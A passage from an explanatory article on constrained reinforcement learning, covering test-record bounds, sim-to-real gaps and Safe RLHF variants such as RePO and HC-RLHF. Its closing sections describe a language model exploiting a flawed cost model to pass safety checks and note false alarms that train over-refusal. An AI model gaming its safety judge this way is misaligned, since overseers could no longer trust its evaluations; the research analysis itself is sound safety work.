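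### What a clean test record shows

If a policy violates its safety rule in a fraction *p* of episodes, the probability of seeing no violation in *n* independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest violation rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Episodes without a violation | Violation rate is below |
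|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For the Safety Gym robot, 3,000 episodes are 3 million steps, almost a third as many as a full training run uses. If any entry into a hazard counts as a violation, 3,000 episodes without one also limit the average cost to at most 1, because at most 0.1 percent of episodes can have any cost and no episode's cost can exceed 1,000. One violation in the 3,000 episodes would raise the bound on the violation rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent.

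A violation rate of 0.1 percent may still be too high. If 1,000 robots each ran 100 episodes a day, there would be 100 violations daily.

The calculation also assumes that developers stopped changing the policy before testing it, and that the test episodes are a fair sample of those it will face in deployment. If they retrain the policy after a failure, they have to start the count of test episodes again from zero. A test of 3,000 episodes in ten warehouses is little evidence of how the policy will behave in an eleventh with a different floor.

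### From the simulator to the robot

When a policy is trained in a simulator, constraint violations during training are harmless, so differences between the simulator and the real machine matter more. Constrained training tends to leave little safety margin for those differences.

Suppose a robot approaches a hazard at 1 metre per second, and the simulated floor lets it brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20 centimetres to stop. Braking late saves time, so the policy learns to start braking 22 centimetres from the edge. The real floor is slightly more slippery and lets the robot brake at only 2 metres per second squared, which lengthens the stopping distance to 25 centimetres. The robot therefore stops 3 centimetres inside the hazard on every approach. No number of tests on the simulated floor would have revealed the problem.

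Kim and Oh's test on the Jackal ground vehicle, described earlier, is one of the few run on hardware. In ten episodes each, their CVaR method had no collisions and CPO had four. If the two policies were equally likely to collide, all four collisions would fall on the same policy about 9 percent of the time, so the result only suggests that limiting the worst episodes helps a policy cope with the real world.

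In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) tested CPO only in simulation, training a robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand incurred a cost whenever it left a cylinder around the straight line between its starting position and the ball. In 500 test runs after training, CPO's policy had fewer violations than two TRPO policies, one of which had trained with a penalty for leaving the cylinder. All three policies succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues conclude that the constraint could make training on real hands safe, but they leave hardware to future work.

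Developers can allow for mismatch between training and deployment by training with a stricter limit, varying the simulator's friction and other properties, or keeping a shield on after training. They still need some idea of how large the mismatch could be.

### When conditions change after deployment

A policy can pass its tests on the real machine and become unsafe months later, when a joint wears out or its task changes. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, using agents that kept learning. In two of their three environments, a running robot with a speed limit lost legs and got them back at intervals of a million steps. In the third, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug in its way. The task changed every two million steps, and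 the sequence ran twice.

CPO's cost jumped when the task switched from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. It jumped again when the button task returned, although CPO had already trained on that task for two million steps. Coursey and colleagues infer that CPO forgot how to satisfy the constraint while learning other tasks.

The table shows the results for the robot arm, averaged over five seeds and all three tasks. The cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees, and the totals cover all of training.

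| Method | Success rate | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0.89 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.12 | 55,758 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0.01 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 | 25,014 |

Coursey and colleagues designed Safe EWC for this problem. It discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. It avoided CPO's jumps in cost, but it completed only 14 percent of its tasks, and an arm that rarely reaches the button has fewer chances to hit the mug. The totals also varied widely, and CPO's standard deviation of 92,071 was larger than its mean.

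These changes were abrupt, and the experiments assumed that the agents knew when each one happened. A gradual fault might be easier to adapt to but harder to notice. Freezing the policy would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent the policy from adapting to a missing leg. An operator who lets the policy keep learning again needs a guarantee that holds during training, which CPO and the Lagrangian methods don't provide.

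### Safe RLHF

Language models constantly face changing conditions because users write prompts that no developer has tested. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. This single score combines goals that can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for a crime may be both the most helpful answer and the most harmful.

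*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness and treated harm as a cost with a limit. It was the first major use of a Lagrangian method for language models. Annotators judged which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when a single question covered both.

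The first set of comparisons trains a reward model *R*, and the second trains a cost model *C*. The cost model estimates the probability that answer *y* to prompt *x* is more harmful than answer *y*′ as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(x,y) - C(x,y'))}}$$

Comparisons determine only differences in cost, so any number could mark the boundary between safe and unsafe. The safety labels fix that boundary at zero, because training pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. A cost of 2 then corresponds to an 88 percent probability that the answer is unsafe.

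Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] + d \le 0$$

Here *d* is an adjustable safety margin, not the cost limit itself. They enforced the constraint with PPO-Lagrangian.

Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. In each round, they collected new answers and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also wrote adversarial prompts to expose remaining weaknesses. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human judges rated the final model as more helpful than the original.

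Part of that improvement probably comes from the new data. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable multiplier's combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The figure of 2.45 percent applies to prompts that the researchers assembled themselves, including a tenth of their adversarial prompts, so it doesn't bound the rate of harmful answers to the public. For their plots of reward and cost, they generated answers with greedy search, which picks the most probable next word at each step. A chat service that samples each word from the model's probabilities would be running a different policy.

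### When safe answers offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, object that a limit on average cost allows what they call "safety compensation". If a very firm refusal has a cost of −10 and a harmful answer to another prompt has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero despite the harmful answer. In Safety Gym, a limit of zero would rule this out, because no step there has a negative cost.

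In one demonstration, a model's average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. More training under the limit on average cost didn't make it safer.

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the harmful part of each cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0, \; C(x,y)\right)\right] = 0$$

Since no term can be negative, the average is zero only if every answer is safe. In each batch, RePO trains on reward alone for answers that the cost model scores as safe. For the others, it subtracts the cost times a penalty weight from the reward. The weight can rise to a cap but never fall.

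The table shows the percentage of safe answers according to two judges, the learned cost model and GPT-4.

| Method | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | Llama 3.2-3B, cost model | Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 23.7 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

RePO did better on both models and with both judges, without reducing average helpfulness. It still fell short of its own constraint, since even the cost model used in its training rated 4 to 9 percent of the answers unsafe. RePO's training aims to satisfy the constraint on every prompt, but that doesn't guarantee anything about prompts the model has never seen.

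### Testing before release, and limits on the worst answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test to Safe RLHF. The method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It measures the average cost of the finished model's answers to them and adds a margin for sampling error. If the total is within the limit, it releases the model; otherwise it returns none.

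Suppose the limit is zero, the test has 4,000 prompts, and costs have a standard deviation of 10. At 90 percent confidence, the margin is about 0.2. A model with a measured average cost of −0.5 passes, while one with an average of −0.1 fails because its true average could be above zero.

In 30 trials that allowed a failure rate of 10 percent, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. The trials weren't fully independent, because Chittepu and colleagues created the training sets by resampling the same data. If the trials had been independent, the true failure rate would be below 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, just enough to support the claim of at most 10 percent.

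This is a deployment guarantee, but a narrow one. It covers only the average learned cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and the paper warns that people may reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, compares the new model's whole distribution of costs, rather than only the average, with that of the model before safety training. Ideally, the new model's cost is lower at every percentile, so its worst answers improve as well as its typical ones. Developers can also give the worst percentiles more weight.

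The cost model classified 97 percent of answers as safe for the version that concentrates on the worst answers, 93 percent for Safe RLHF, and 92 percent for the version that weights all percentiles equally. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the version that concentrates on the worst answers less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29 percent of prompts and more harmful on 25 percent, with ties on the rest, which is a small difference for three seeds.

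The constraint also adds up only the improvements, so a model can satisfy it even if its worst answers become more harmful. The experiments required a total of 10, which the model would reach if the safer half of its answers each improved by 20. The paper's guarantee therefore also requires that no percentile gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that training usually comes close to meeting this condition by the end.

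Other successors change where or how developers apply the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still tests its algorithm on an average limit like Safe RLHF's, with a cost model from the same project.

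### When the cost model is wrong

In Safety Gym, the simulator detects directly whether the robot is in a hazard, but for a language model, another network has to estimate the cost. The cost models from the three rounds of Safe RLHF correctly classified between 85 and 96 percent of test answers as safe or unsafe, and they picked the more harmful of two answers about 75 percent of the time.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger errors and finds that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. For instance, the model rated as unsafe an answer that advised a novelist to call a locksmith, since nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. In a larger test, human experts confirmed that 714 of 1,000 answers were safe, but the cost model had flagged at least 628 of those as harmful.

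They partly blame the training data. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A harmless answer may then get a positive cost because the other answers were even safer. This assessment comes from a rival team. Its error rate differs so much from the one Dai and colleagues measured that the choice of prompts, or the method of turning scores into labels, probably explains part of the gap.

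False alarms mostly make a model less useful, by training it to refuse harmless requests. Missed harms are more dangerous because training can push the model towards them. The language model earns more reward for helpful but harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe, and a Lagrange multiplier won't increase in response to them. Peng and colleagues had to scale their reward and cost terms carefully to keep the language model from writing meaningless text that scored well. RLHF usually also penalises moving too far from the original model, which limits this kind of exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

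Results look better when the same cost model is used for training and evaluation, because the evaluation can't reveal the model's own mistakes. In the RePO experiments, Safe RLHF raised the share of safe answers from Alpaca-7B by 47 percentage points according to the cost model and by 27 according to GPT-4. The two evaluations used mostly different prompts, so the gap may not be due to the policy exploiting the cost model's mistakes.

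Pandit and colleagues have the same difficulty with their own method, which uses a new cost model and a fixed penalty on the average excess. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, their cost model rated 106 of the method's answers safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. In a broader set of 1,172 prompts, human judges found the method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 and more harmful on 455.

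An unreliable judge also weakens the testing bound. If the judge misses a tenth of harmful answers at random, 3,000 answers with no harm detected still put the true rate below about 0.11 percent. But if the language model has learned during training to write the kind of harmful answer the judge misses, it could pass the same test while giving harmful answers every day.
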